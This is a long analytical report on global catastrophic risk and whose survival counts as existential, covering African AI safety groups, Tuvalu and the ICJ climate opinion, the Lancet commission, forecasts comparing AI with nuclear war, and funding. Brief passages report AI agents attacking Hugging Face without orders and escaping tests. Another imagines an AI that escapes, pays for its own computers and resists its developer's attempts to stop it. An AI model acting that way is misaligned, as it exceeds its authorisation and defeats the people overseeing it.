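AI Safety South Africa also ran a three-month fellowship on how AI systems can cooperate. Its ten fellows had mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the fellowship ended in April 2026. One purpose was to help researchers whose passports make it hard to work in Britain or America, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*.

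The second group is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town and a partner launched in September 2025 (UCT News, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). Its researchers study harms that Africans already face. The UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus* lists AI-related violence against women and tools for detecting disinformation in African languages. A test in isiZulu could also reveal dangerous answers that English tests miss, so the two kinds of work overlap.

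AI4D's *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* found meaningful government activity on AI safety in only a handful of African countries and recommended creating an African AI safety institute. According to Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*, volunteers in East Africa taught an AI safety course to 40 learners from six countries in 2025, and 22 finished it.

### Pandemics and South Africa's bombs

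Some of the most useful African work on global catastrophes has come from people who don't describe their work that way. The African Union launched the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) in 2017, after Ebola had killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. In August 2024, Africa CDC declared mpox a continental emergency, a day before the World Health Organization declared a global one. An engineered virus would probably look like a natural outbreak at first, so the laboratories that detect natural outbreaks would have to detect it too.

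Early warning also depends on how other countries react. After scientists in Botswana and South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of governments restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that fears similar restrictions may hesitate to report the next alarming finding. Africa CDC's surveillance is in substance existential-risk work, though most of its staff fight diseases that threaten thousands or millions of people but could not end humanity.

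South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them by 1991, the only country to give up an arsenal it had made itself. By simple proportion with the mildest of Xia's scenarios, in which 100 small weapons produce 5 million tonnes of soot, six would produce

5 million × 6 / 100 = 300,000 tonnes,

too little for a nuclear winter. The greater value lay in the precedent. South Africa became an influential voice for disarmament, and African states opened the Treaty of Pelindaba, which bans nuclear weapons from the continent, for signature in 1996. It came into force in 2009. South Africa's example would be hard to follow with AI, because no inspector can confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a model.

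### Duties to people not yet born

Many African philosophers think a community includes the dead, the living and the unborn, and that the living hold land and water in trust for all of them. A woman who draws water from her great-grandparents' well cannot repay them, but she can show gratitude by leaving the well in good order for her descendants.

A trustee's duty doesn't grow with the number of descendants. She must pass on the well whether ten people or ten thousand will drink from it, and she has no duty to bring as many people as possible into existence. In Bostrom's calculation, by contrast, protecting 10^16 future lives is worth a million times as much as protecting 10^10.

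The idea of a trust also avoids a puzzle about harm. If a government burns its forests, it changes which couples meet and which children are born. Those children can hardly complain that the fires made them worse off, because without the fires they would not exist. But the community would exist either way, so losing the forest does make it worse off.

It is less clear how far into the future the duty reaches. The Cameroonian philosopher Ernest-Marie Mbonda raises this question in the Intergenerational Foundation's *Thoughts on our Obligations to Future Generations* (2022). One answer draws on Ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which people become fully human through their relationships. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes a talk in which the philosopher Thaddeus Metz used Ubuntu to explain why someone should rescue their mother before a stranger, because they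 share a long-standing tie. Nobody has such a tie to a person born 100,000 years from now. *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations* (2026) instead bases the duty on the dignity of people not yet born, which need not diminish with distance in time.

The Kenyan scholar John Mbiti claimed in 1969 that traditional African societies had no concept of a distant future. The American Academy of Religion's *Back to the Future* (2026), a conference session on his work, calls the claim controversial, and critics object that he generalized from a few East African languages. Even if he was right, people who do not think about the distant future could still have a reason to oppose extinction. If every generation has a duty to hand the community on to the next, no generation may be the last. That duty does not settle how much a poor generation should sacrifice to make extinction slightly less likely.

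### The claims of people alive now

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. Charity evaluators estimate that preventing one such death costs around 5,000 dollars. The ILINA Program sought money for stipends of 12,000 dollars, according to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, and the same sum could save two or three children. Counting only people alive today, a fellowship would do as much good if it lowered the chance of extinction by

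2.4 / 8 billion = 3 in 10 billion.

That sounds easy to achieve, but nobody can tell whether any particular fellowship achieves it, whereas health workers can count malaria cases.

Political incentives also strengthen the objection. A contributor to an online discussion of the book *Essays on Longtermism* writes that in Africa "the future" often means the next election, harvest or round of donor money. The Global Center on AI Governance found that about two-thirds of South Africans understood very little about what "AI" means. A minister would therefore win few votes by protecting them from it.

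Abungu and his co-authors call preventing an AI catastrophe "one of several important concerns" and do not claim that it is obviously the most important. Some of their proposals, such as better pay for data workers, would help people now even if no catastrophe came. Other work defines safety more broadly. The plan that AI4D summarizes also covers electronic waste and lost call-centre jobs, and speakers in Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) wanted early-warning systems and tests in more than 25 African languages.

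These replies are most convincing where one measure serves both purposes, as disease surveillance does, but they do not show that a health ministry should move money from mosquito nets to research on loss of control of AI. A foreign ministry faces an easier choice because it will send someone to the AI negotiations anyway, and training that person costs much less than a malaria programme.

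## Whose survival counts as existential

Ranking catastrophes requires deciding whose survival is at stake. Bostrom's definition concerns humanity as a whole. Island governments and many climate researchers also call a danger existential when it could end a single nation. Some critics suspect that researchers in the field's British and American core have mistaken one group's fears for everyone's.

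### One island, two verdicts

Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues, a mostly European group of climate researchers, set out the wider definition in *The existential risk space of climate change* (2022). They define an existential risk as a threat to the existence of a subject, which can be a person, a community, a nation state or humanity. The risk must threaten physical survival or basic needs such as water, food, health and shelter. A loss of well-being normally does not qualify, but a state that could not offer its people an acceptable life might be an exception, because the state itself might not survive.

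Huggel and colleagues use the word "existential" at every scale, so they ask writers always to specify whose existence they mean. By their definition, the 2021 floods in western Germany were existential for many residents and some small communities, but not for the wider society.

Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people on nine low islands, is a good test case. Researchers led by Paul Kench in Auckland found that its land area grew by about 3 per cent between 1971 and 2014, because waves piled up sand and gravel. But an island that keeps its size can still become uninhabitable if the sea floods it often and salt ruins the soil and groundwater. The table compares the verdicts on four possible futures.

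| Outcome | Existential for the core? | Existential for Huggel and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Floods become more frequent, but people can stay | No | Probably not |
| Everyone moves abroad safely and the islands are empty | No | Yes for the nation, probably not for each person |
| Water and food run short and people cannot leave | No | Yes for the nation and its people |
| Humanity dies out | Yes | Yes, at every scale |

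The second outcome is quite plausible. Under a treaty signed in 2023, Australia admits up to 280 Tuvaluans a year. Ignoring births and deaths, the whole population could leave in

10,000 / 280 ≈ 36 years.

Even if every Tuvaluan were then safe and well fed in Brisbane, Tuvalu would no longer exist as a place where people live together. Researchers in the core would regard this as a tragedy that affected about one person in 800,000 and from which humanity would recover.

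The choice of definition affects spending, though less directly than it seems. Suppose that a billion dollars' worth of sea walls and raised land would cut the chance of losing Tuvalu from 90 to 40 per cent. In expectation, 5,000 people would keep their country. Suppose also that the same sum spent on detecting engineered diseases would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. That would save an expected

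8 billion / 1 million = 8,000 lives

among people alive today, and 10 billion if Bostrom's 10^16 future lives count too. A foundation that funds only work on existential risk in the core's sense would never consider the sea walls. One that adopted the wider definition would consider both projects, but it might still choose the disease work, since 8,000 deaths are worse than 5,000 people losing their country. To put Tuvalu first, it would need a further reason. It might think that a nation is worth more than the sum of its members' interests, or that the countries that warmed the climate owe Tuvalu protection.

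Huggel and colleagues hint at this last reason when they write that a precise definition matters for what affected people and states are entitled to. The core mostly uses "existential" to set priorities among the world's problems, but a government whose country may disappear can use the word to support a claim against those responsible.

### Island states before the International Court of Justice

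Islanders described the danger in these terms long before Bostrom's paper. In 1987 Maumoon Abdul Gayoom, the president of the Maldives, told the UN General Assembly that a two-metre rise in the sea would mean the death of a nation. Huggel and colleagues report that the UN's climate panel (IPCC) did not use the word "existential" in its 2014 assessment but applied it to small island states in 2022.

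The islands also took their case to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a law firm's summary, traces the case to a campaign by law students at the University of the South Pacific. More than 130 states came to support the campaign. In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the court what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gases, and what the consequences are for states that cause significant harm, particularly to small island states.

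The judges gave their unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025. They noted that some participants saw a threat to "the very existence of their State", and they themselves called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions that imperils all forms of life", without defining "existential". They relied mainly on the IPCC's reports, but Huggel and colleagues point out that none of the key risks in those reports reaches the level of a threat to human civilization. By the core's definition, then, the judges went further than their evidence.

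Their legal conclusions do not depend on the phrase, however. The judges found that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, a far lower threshold than extinction or even the loss of a country. Any state may demand that another stop breaking this duty, but only an injured state can claim compensation for itself. It must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful conduct and its own losses. That is difficult when many countries have emitted the gases, though the judges did not consider it impossible.

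A country that may lose its land has more to gain from the passages on territory. A state can claim fishing rights up to 200 nautical miles, or about 370 kilometres, from its coast. A single inhabited island far from any neighbour can therefore give it

π × 370² ≈ 430,000 square kilometres

of sea, an area larger than Germany. The judges found that states need not redraw these limits as the coast recedes, so a government in exile might still be able to sell fishing licences.

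The islands also wanted a strong presumption that a state continues to exist after losing its territory and people. The judges were more cautious, writing that if a state loses one of its constituent elements, this "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood". IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* describes this as important for small island states, but the wording does not settle what happens when both the land and the resident population are gone. The opinion is also advisory, so it does not legally oblige anyone to protect the islands from the sea.

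### Worlds that have already ended

In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) argue that writers on human extinction treat the world of white, industrial societies as the whole world and try to secure those societies' future. They also argue that this literature presents apocalypse as still to come, although many Indigenous and colonized peoples have already lived through one. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, a personal essay from the climate justice movement, describes today's global civilization as built on the ashes of others.

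In 1946 the United States moved all 167 residents of Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, off the atoll so that it could test nuclear weapons there. It exploded 23 over the next twelve years. Some families returned in the 1970s but had to leave again because their food was radioactive. The Marshall Islands later took part in the climate case in The Hague. Huggel and colleagues would count the tests as an existential catastrophe for the community. Under Bostrom's definition, the tests were a local harm, and the existential danger was the war the United States was preparing for.

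Geographers at University College London estimated in 2019 that disease, war and the collapse of societies killed about 55 million people in the Americas in the century after Columbus arrived, roughly a tenth of the world's population. That would qualify as a global catastrophe under a common threshold of 10 per cent, so the Heidelberg centre's work on the conquest is also research on a global catastrophe.

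Mitchell and Chaudhury are less convincing about motives. A programme to detect asteroids or new diseases can protect people in Nairobi as well as in Oxford, whatever its founders' motives. Their criticism of which measures writers recommend, and who would bear the burden, is stronger. *Apocalypse from Below* places them among environmental thinkers who fear that apocalyptic politics leads to authoritarian and discriminatory policies, but notes that other theorists have recently defended such politics. The island states' experience offers some support for that defence, because these states have used the prospect of their own disappearance to make demands on much more powerful countries.

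### Who should define the risk

A related criticism came from inside the field's British and American core. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, posted the first version of *Democratising Risk* in 2021 (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). In the later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a small and fairly uniform group has built its own values into the definition of existential risk. They identify three: longtermism, a wish to improve on human biology through technology, and the belief that a larger total of well-being is always better.

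Few people hold all three views. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right, and fewer still would want to maximize total well-being. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of an association for human enhancement, 90 per cent were men.

These values matter most in the half of Bostrom's definition about humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp describe a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years with little new technology. Bostrom's later work would classify this as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction. A permanent return to life without farming would also count, although humans lived that way for most of their history. Mitchell and Chaudhury's question is a good one here, because a hunter-gatherer might see such a future as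 the survival of her world.

Cremer and Kemp propose separating the scientific study of extinction from the debate about which futures are good. They want the field to recruit people with more varied beliefs, survey the public and submit its policy proposals to citizens' assemblies. One proposal they would submit is Bostrom's suggestion that dangerous inventions might require constant surveillance of everyone, though citizens might prefer to ban the inventions.

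They also expect diverse groups to make better judgements. They cite a model by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page in which people with different methods solve problems better than a group of similar experts, because one person can continue where another gets stuck. But everyone in that model agrees on what counts as a better solution. The result may apply to estimating the chance of a pandemic, but it is little help in choosing between saving Tuvalu and reducing the risk of extinction, because people disagree about the goal.

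Democracy on a world scale might not help the islanders either. If organizers drew 1,000 people at random from all of humanity, the expected number of Tuvaluans would be

1,000 × 10,000 / 8 billion = 0.00125,

or one in every 800 assemblies. The UN General Assembly, where Tuvalu has the same vote as India, represents individuals far less equally but gives small nations a voice.

### The case for the narrow definition

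Defenders of the core's definition can reply that the wider one is too broad to be useful. About 60 million people die each year, and most faced a threat to their survival beforehand, so the wider definition covers much of medicine. Huggel and colleagues can answer that their term is clear as long as the writer says whose survival is at stake. They also want measurable thresholds, such as the combination of heat and humidity beyond which nobody can survive prolonged exposure. Thresholds would make the term precise, but risks to humanity as a whole would still need a separate name, because Tuvaluans can move to Australia and ask others for help, while extinction would leave nobody to help or rebuild.

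Extinction would also end every culture, including Tuvalu's, so anyone who cares about the survival of nations has a reason to prevent it. The strength of that reason depends on the probabilities. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the sea will empty the islands by some date and a 1 per cent chance that extinction will happen first, a Tuvaluan who wants her country to continue should worry mostly about the sea.

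A third reply is that an argument can be true even if the person making it is rich and lives in California. Cremer and Kemp accept that a view can be unrepresentative and still correct, and that most people would want to avoid extinction. A group's make-up matters more when it has to rely on judgement because there are no data. If everyone who estimates the danger from AI has a similar education and similar friends, they may share the same mistakes, and their agreement is then weak evidence.

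### Words, values and surveys

Much of the disagreement would disappear if people referred to "extinction" or "loss of the country" instead of "existential risk". *Climate Change Is—and Is Not—an Existential Risk*, a paper from the American think tank R Street, accepts that climate change threatens the existence of low-lying island countries but finds no evidence that it threatens humanity's. Someone in Britain or the United States and someone in Tuvalu could agree with both statements.

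They might still disagree about whether losing a nation is bad in itself, beyond the harm to its members. The African idea of a community that its living members hold in trust suggests that it is. They might also disagree about how much responsibility matters. The judges in The Hague cite IPCC figures showing that developed countries produced 57 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries 0.4 per cent. A calculation of expected lives leaves out this difference, but most people think that those who cause damage should be the first to pay for it.

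Surveys could show how widely people share these values. In 2019 the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked British and American participants to compare a world without a catastrophe, one in which 80 per cent of people die, and one in which everyone does. Most ranked extinction worst but saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying than between 80 per cent and everyone dying. We would expect this from people who count present lives, since the first difference is about 6.4 billion deaths and the second 1.6 billion. More participants considered extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term future, so the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

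Researchers could ask the same questions in Tuvalu, Nigeria, India and Japan. They could also ask whether it is worse for 10,000 people to lose their homes if they are a whole nation than if they come from many countries. Any difference between the two cases would measure the value people place on the nation itself. If islanders and Californians gave similar answers, the charge that the core's priorities are peculiar to its members would be much weaker. If their answers differed, funders would still have to decide whose to follow.

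## Whether artificial intelligence should come first

People who care only about preventing extinction can still disagree about which danger deserves the most money. The table sets Toby Ord's estimates, which are close to the core's usual ranking, beside the priorities of groups elsewhere. The third column shows which way Ord moved each estimate in July 2024, as the Australian philosopher Peter Singer summarizes it in *Will we survive the next 100 years?*

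| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next century (2020) | His revision (2024) | Groups elsewhere that give it priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | Lower in some respects, higher in others | Existential Risk Observatory, PauseAI, SaferAI, Concordia AI, ILINA Program |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 if engineered, 1 in 10,000 if natural | Lower in some respects, higher in others | ORCG, Adapt Research, Good Ancestors |
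| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Higher | ALLFED, Adapt Research, ORCG |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Lower | Global Challenges Foundation, Breakthrough |

Ord raised his estimate for nuclear war because of the war in Ukraine. He lowered his estimate for climate change because new evidence made the most extreme warming seem less likely.

The groups also rank dangers by different standards. The Dutch campaigners, like Ord, start from the probability that a danger will end humanity. The Global Challenges Foundation gives more weight to the severity of damage already under way. ORCG, the ILINA Program and the New Zealanders Boyd and Wilson ask what their own countries can change, and ALLFED asks how much good each dollar would do. Two groups could therefore choose different work even if they agreed on every probability.

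### What the Lancet commission compared

Public health specialists recently made their own comparison. In December 2022 the medical journal *The Lancet* announced a commission on global threats to health, led by Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray of the University of Washington. Its 35 members presented their findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. AzerNEWS's *Nuclear war and AI could threaten human survival* reports that they examined more than 300 threats and identified 17 "existential risks". The commission did identify 17 threats, but that label is wrong for most of them, because it thinks only two could cause extinction this century.

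The commission measures harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. In the commission's main forecast, the other 15 threats each cause more than a billion DALYs by 2100. COVID-19 caused about 500 million, according to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026). NDTV's *AI, Nuclear War, Bioweapons May Trigger End Of Humanity By 2100* lists smoking, high blood pressure, income inequality and natural pandemics among the threats.

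World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the commission estimates how much policy could change by subtracting the losses in a plausible best future from those in a plausible worst one. For example, holding warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would save 1.89 billion healthy years. Up to 1.5 billion would be at risk if foreign aid for health collapsed, and sub-Saharan Africa would suffer nearly 70 per cent of that loss. The figure for malicious use of AI is 10.4 billion, and Anderson gives 23 billion for obesity. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes the losses from AI and obesity as about the same, so the two reports may be using different measures.

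Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) reports that the commission did not intend these figures as a ranking. It arranged the threats in a pyramid and put nuclear war and malicious use of AI at the top because both could cause extinction by 2100, which does not mean that they are equally likely.

The commission bases its argument about nuclear war on famine, which would reach regions far from the fighting. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* adds that the commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. The commission also describes people using AI to design biological weapons or to attack hospitals and banks. It includes loss of control as well, although "malicious use" is a poor name for a danger that can arise without anyone intending harm.

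The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely before 2100. Murray also considered it too early to include mirror life, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, according to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*. Leaving out smaller eruptions is more questionable. ORCG's policy brief gives a one-in-six chance per century of an eruption as large as Tambora's, or about 13 per cent over the commission's 75 years. ORCG and ALLFED would want governments to prepare for such an eruption.

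### Extinction and catastrophe give different rankings

The commission took its odds of extinction from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organization, held in 2022. The institute asked 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and 80 specialists. Its results also cover a lesser catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows the median estimates for 2100.

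| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.4% | 3% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2% | 12% |
| Nuclear war kills more than a tenth of humanity | 4% | 8% |

The two groups differed widely on how large the risk of extinction was, but both rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause it. For the lesser catastrophe, the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first. Their estimates could therefore justify starting with nuclear war for a group that studies global catastrophic risk, and with AI for a group that studies only extinction.

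The choice of forecaster also affects the commission's DALYs. Suppose that extinction came in 2063, halfway through its period, when 10 billion people were alive. Humanity would lose roughly

10 billion × 37 years = 370 billion years

of life before 2100. A 3 per cent chance of this is worth 11 billion years, and a 0.4 per cent chance 1.5 billion. The commission's 10.4 billion is closer to the first, though it may have reached that figure in another way. Obesity, at 23 billion, would still cost more. But the count stops in 2100, so it leaves out all the later generations on which the core's argument depends.

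These forecasts also date from 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tournament's participants underestimated the progress that followed. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The mistake is a good reason to expect faster progress than the forecasters did, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because the ability to solve hard problems does not imply a tendency to harm people. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He knows the latest models far better than the 2022 forecasters could, but this is one person's estimate.

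### Resilient foods against AI safety

David Denkenberger of ALLFED and three colleagues compared food and AI directly in a 2022 paper. They asked how much a dollar spent on resilient foods or on AI safety would improve humanity's long-term prospects. For food, the calculation multiplies three main quantities and divides by the cost:

- the chance of a catastrophe that ruins harvests;
- the share of humanity's long-term potential that such a catastrophe would destroy;
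- the part of that loss that preparation would prevent.

For AI, Denkenberger and his colleagues started with the chance that highly capable AI would ruin humanity's future, then estimated how much of that risk further research would remove.

Nobody knows these numbers, so the team gave each one a range. A computer picked a random value from every range, compared the two uses of money and repeated this many times. When the team used a survey of researchers for some of the inputs, food did better in about 86 per cent of the runs, even for the hundred-millionth dollar spent on it. For the next dollar spent at the time, food did better in about 99 per cent of the runs, because the field was so small that its first projects would achieve the most. One author's own inputs gave 95 and 99 per cent.

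The team could reverse the result only by making the three to five most important inputs pessimistic at once. But Denkenberger and his colleagues warned that the model itself might be wrong, which greatly reduced their overall confidence. Denkenberger runs a charity that such spending would support.

A simplified version with invented inputs shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, or 18 per cent over 20 years. It would destroy 10 per cent of humanity's long-term potential, and 100 million dollars of preparation would prevent a tenth of that loss. The gain is

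18% × 10% × 10% = 0.18 per cent

of humanity's potential. Suppose also that AI has a 10 per cent chance of destroying all of that potential and that 3 billion dollars of research would remove a twentieth of the risk. That is a gain of 0.5 per cent, or 0.017 per cent for each 100 million dollars, so food does about eleven times as much good per dollar.

Now change only the damage from nuclear war. Ord gives such a war a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If the war itself has a 63 per cent chance, as the Argentine study's annual figure implies, it would destroy on average only

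0.1% / 63% ≈ 0.16 per cent

of humanity's potential. The gain from food falls to about 0.003 per cent, and AI safety becomes almost six times better. By contrast, tripling the original risk from AI to 30 per cent would only cut food's lead from eleven times to just under four. In this version, the assumption about whether humanity would recover from a nuclear war moves the answer more than the dispute about AI does. Denkenberger's team found that no single input could reverse its result, probably because its ranges gave little weight to damage as low as Ord's figures imply.

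### The case for AI first in late 2026

In 2024 Ord was somewhat reassured that companies were focusing on chatbots, which did not act by themselves. Companies now give AI agents far more freedom, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents can carry out an attack without orders. Ord also feared that competition would lead companies to neglect safety, and other escapes from tests that year give that fear some support.

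Agents are also improving quickly. If the length of the software tasks they can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, as in the study that the UN's AI panel cites, progress from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a 40-hour week requires 5.3 doublings, or

5.3 × 4 ≈ 21 months to 5.3 × 7 ≈ 37 months.

The EU took more than five years to go from the first draft of its AI Act to enforcing the rules for the most capable models. If governments wait for better evidence, the systems they regulate may be very different by the time they act. Governments can't delay preparing emergency food indefinitely either, since a nuclear war could start in any year, but food stocks and plans would not become obsolete as quickly as AI rules.

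People would also have no second chance against an AI system that set out to kill everyone, because even an island refuge could not keep it out.

Companies have begun to acknowledge the danger formally. CNN reports that Anthropic wrote in documents for its public share sale that its models could pose a "catastrophic or existential risk to humanity". This is only modest evidence, because companies list remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves against lawsuits.

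The incidents are stronger evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of agents than that agents could overpower humanity. The July attack killed nobody. It should raise estimates of extinction risk, but less than it raises estimates of the risk of further break-ins.

### The case for preparing for all hazards

Many AI disasters would leave most people alive, and the food stocks, radios and disease laboratories that governments keep for other emergencies would help the survivors. The Lancet commission says resilient food systems will help determine how well societies withstand future threats, and Infobae notes that its 17 threats can worsen one another.

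Uncertainty about AI is another reason to value measures that work in many disasters. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI run from 0.4 per cent by 2100 to more than 10 per cent within a decade, and a food stock is useful whichever is right. But this uncertainty does not make AI a low priority. Averaging the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent and the specialists' 3 per cent gives 1.7 per cent, still 17 times Ord's 2020 estimate for nuclear war.

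The argument from comparative advantage is more convincing. Suppose that an agriculture ministry in Buenos Aires accepts Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI and 0.1 per cent for nuclear war. With a year's work, it could reduce the first risk by one part in a million and the second by one part in a thousand. The gains are

10% / 1,000,000 = 0.00001 per cent and 0.1% / 1,000 = 0.0001 per cent,

so the ministry does ten times more good by planning for a failed harvest, although it considers AI a hundred times more dangerous. The same reasoning would send an engineer at OpenAI, or an official in Brussels who can inspect its models, to work on AI. It gives a private donor less guidance, because money can go to either.

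### What would change the order

People who put AI first should lower their estimates of its risk if companies gave agents more freedom for several years and serious incidents still became rarer. A test for deception that models could not recognize or cheat on would be even more reassuring. They should also move money towards work on food if researchers found that a worldwide collapse would probably be permanent. The case for doing so would be stronger if the UN's panel on nuclear war estimated in 2027 that such a war would produce a lot of soot.

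A low estimate would weaken the case for emergency food, and so would a rehearsal in which officials could not get stored grain to the people who needed it.

Advocates of an all-hazards approach should give AI more weight if an AI system escaped, paid for its own computers and kept running for weeks while its developer tried to stop it. They should also do so if a small country's inspections or diplomacy demonstrably made an American or Chinese laboratory change how it trains its models. Comparative advantage would then no longer be a reason to leave AI to others.

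## Whether these groups change policy, and who pays for them

A laboratory that changes how it trains its models after a small country complains may have had other reasons for the change. The same doubt applies to most successes reported by groups outside Britain and the United States, because these groups are small and usually ask for things that larger organizations also want.

### Testing a claim of influence

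A claim that a group changed policy is convincing when the group made a specific proposal on a known date, an official text later changed to match it, someone who worked on the text says the proposal mattered, and other explanations for the change are weak. Few claims meet all four conditions.

A match alone proves little. ORCG criticized gaps and vague passages in the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, and found that the final version had improved on many of these points. But suppose that a group makes 20 proposals during a negotiation, and that pressure from larger organizations would have got 30 per cent of them adopted anyway. The group can then expect

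20 × 0.3 = 6

successes even if nobody reads a word it writes. A list of adopted proposals is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the rejected ones. A match in some unusual detail, such as a definition nobody else had suggested, is much better evidence.

Testimony has its own weaknesses. In its annual report, the Centre for Future Generations quotes a Norwegian member of parliament who said he had never learned so much about a new topic in one meeting. He does not say that the meeting changed his vote, and the centre chose which remarks to print. Officials who change a text at a lobbyist's suggestion may prefer not to say so. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, says that it persuaded the government to let a public fund support work on global catastrophic risks, but that it cannot publish all its evidence. Donors may be able to check that evidence in confidence, but other people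 have to rely on the charity's account.

Citations are easier to check than influence. A new research centre in Stockholm plans to count how often laws and white papers cite its tools and data, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *PRESCIENT*. A 2025 European Commission report drew on the Centre for Future Generations' thinking about AI and jobs. But officials may cite a study to support a decision they have already made, or use one without citing it.

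The charity Good Ancestors asked Australia's Treasury to create an AI safety institute in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025). It argued that an institute would reassure a worried public, speed up the use of safe AI and win Australia a share of the market for checking AI systems. The government announced the institute ten months later, and the industry minister, Tim Ayres, also stressed the economic opportunities of AI in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*. However, the government might well have created one anyway, because Australia had joined the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, before the submission, and several of its allies already had institutes.

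Even a slight influence could have been worth the effort. The institute will receive 30 million Australian dollars over four years. If Good Ancestors raised the chance of that decision by five percentage points, it moved an expected

30 million × 0.05 = 1.5 million dollars

of public money, probably far more than the submission cost to write. Whether that money achieves much is another matter. In Kate Chaney's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), the independent member of parliament complains that the British institute receives 16 times more. She thinks this helped it to get early access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

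The table applies the test to one possible influence from each position.

| Group | Possible influence | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | More Americans name AI as a likely cause of extinction | Small at most | Articles raised awareness in experiments, but AI incidents explain the recent rise better |
| Centre for Future Generations | EU leaders took up the idea of a "CERN for AI" | Developed the idea but did not start it | The Commission's president raised it in 2024, before the centre's reports |
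| Simon Institute | UN documents discuss existential risk | Real but modest | It wrote a UN study, but Ord and others had reached Guterres's office earlier |
| Global Challenges Foundation | New UN offices for long-term risks | No success yet | Governments only took note of a similar proposal in 2024 |
| ORCG and ALLFED | Argentina plans for a loss of sunlight | Partial | Their chapter reached the drafters' manual, but perhaps not the adopted plan |
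| Boyd and Wilson | New Zealand requires a diesel reserve | Doubtful | Officials designed it for late tankers, not for years without trade |
| Good Ancestors | Australia has an AI safety institute | Plausible | The proposal came first, but so did Australia's international commitments |
| Concordia AI | Chinese guidance covers loss of control | Plausible but unproven | Officials moved towards scientists' views while models also became more capable |
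| ILINA Program | African governments take catastrophic AI risk seriously | Too early to judge | It mainly trains young researchers, who may need years to reach influential posts |

The Simon Institute's case is unusual because its role in writing UN reports is known. According to Digital Watch, the institute produced the first UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change, for a review of the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risk. It also co-wrote a report with the UN's disaster office on hazards that can escalate. These reports do not commit any government to anything.

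### Grants and budgets

ORCG's largest known grants are for AI. Open Philanthropy, the American funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $110,000 for the group's AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. It recommended another $212,510 over two years for the AI Risk Explorer, a website about ways AI could cause large-scale harm. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors from London, supported ORCG's work on the EU's Code of Practice. The two Open Philanthropy grants total $322,510, almost six times the $55,000 that ORCG sought in its emergency appeal to keep its other projects alive. ALLFED also appealed to donors that spring, asking for $800,000 to avoid cutting its budget in half.

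Comparable figures from elsewhere measure different things, but they give an idea of the scale.

| Organization | Place | Published figure | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Brussels | €7.28 million spent in 2025 | Two foundations at first, now a wider group |
| Simon Institute | Geneva | $1.46 million over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Stockholm | 500 million kronor at its founding | László Szombatfalvy |
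| Institute for Futures Studies | Stockholm | 41 million kronor for one project | Swedish research funding |
| ILINA Program | Nairobi | Stipends of $12,000 per fellow | Sought from donors online |

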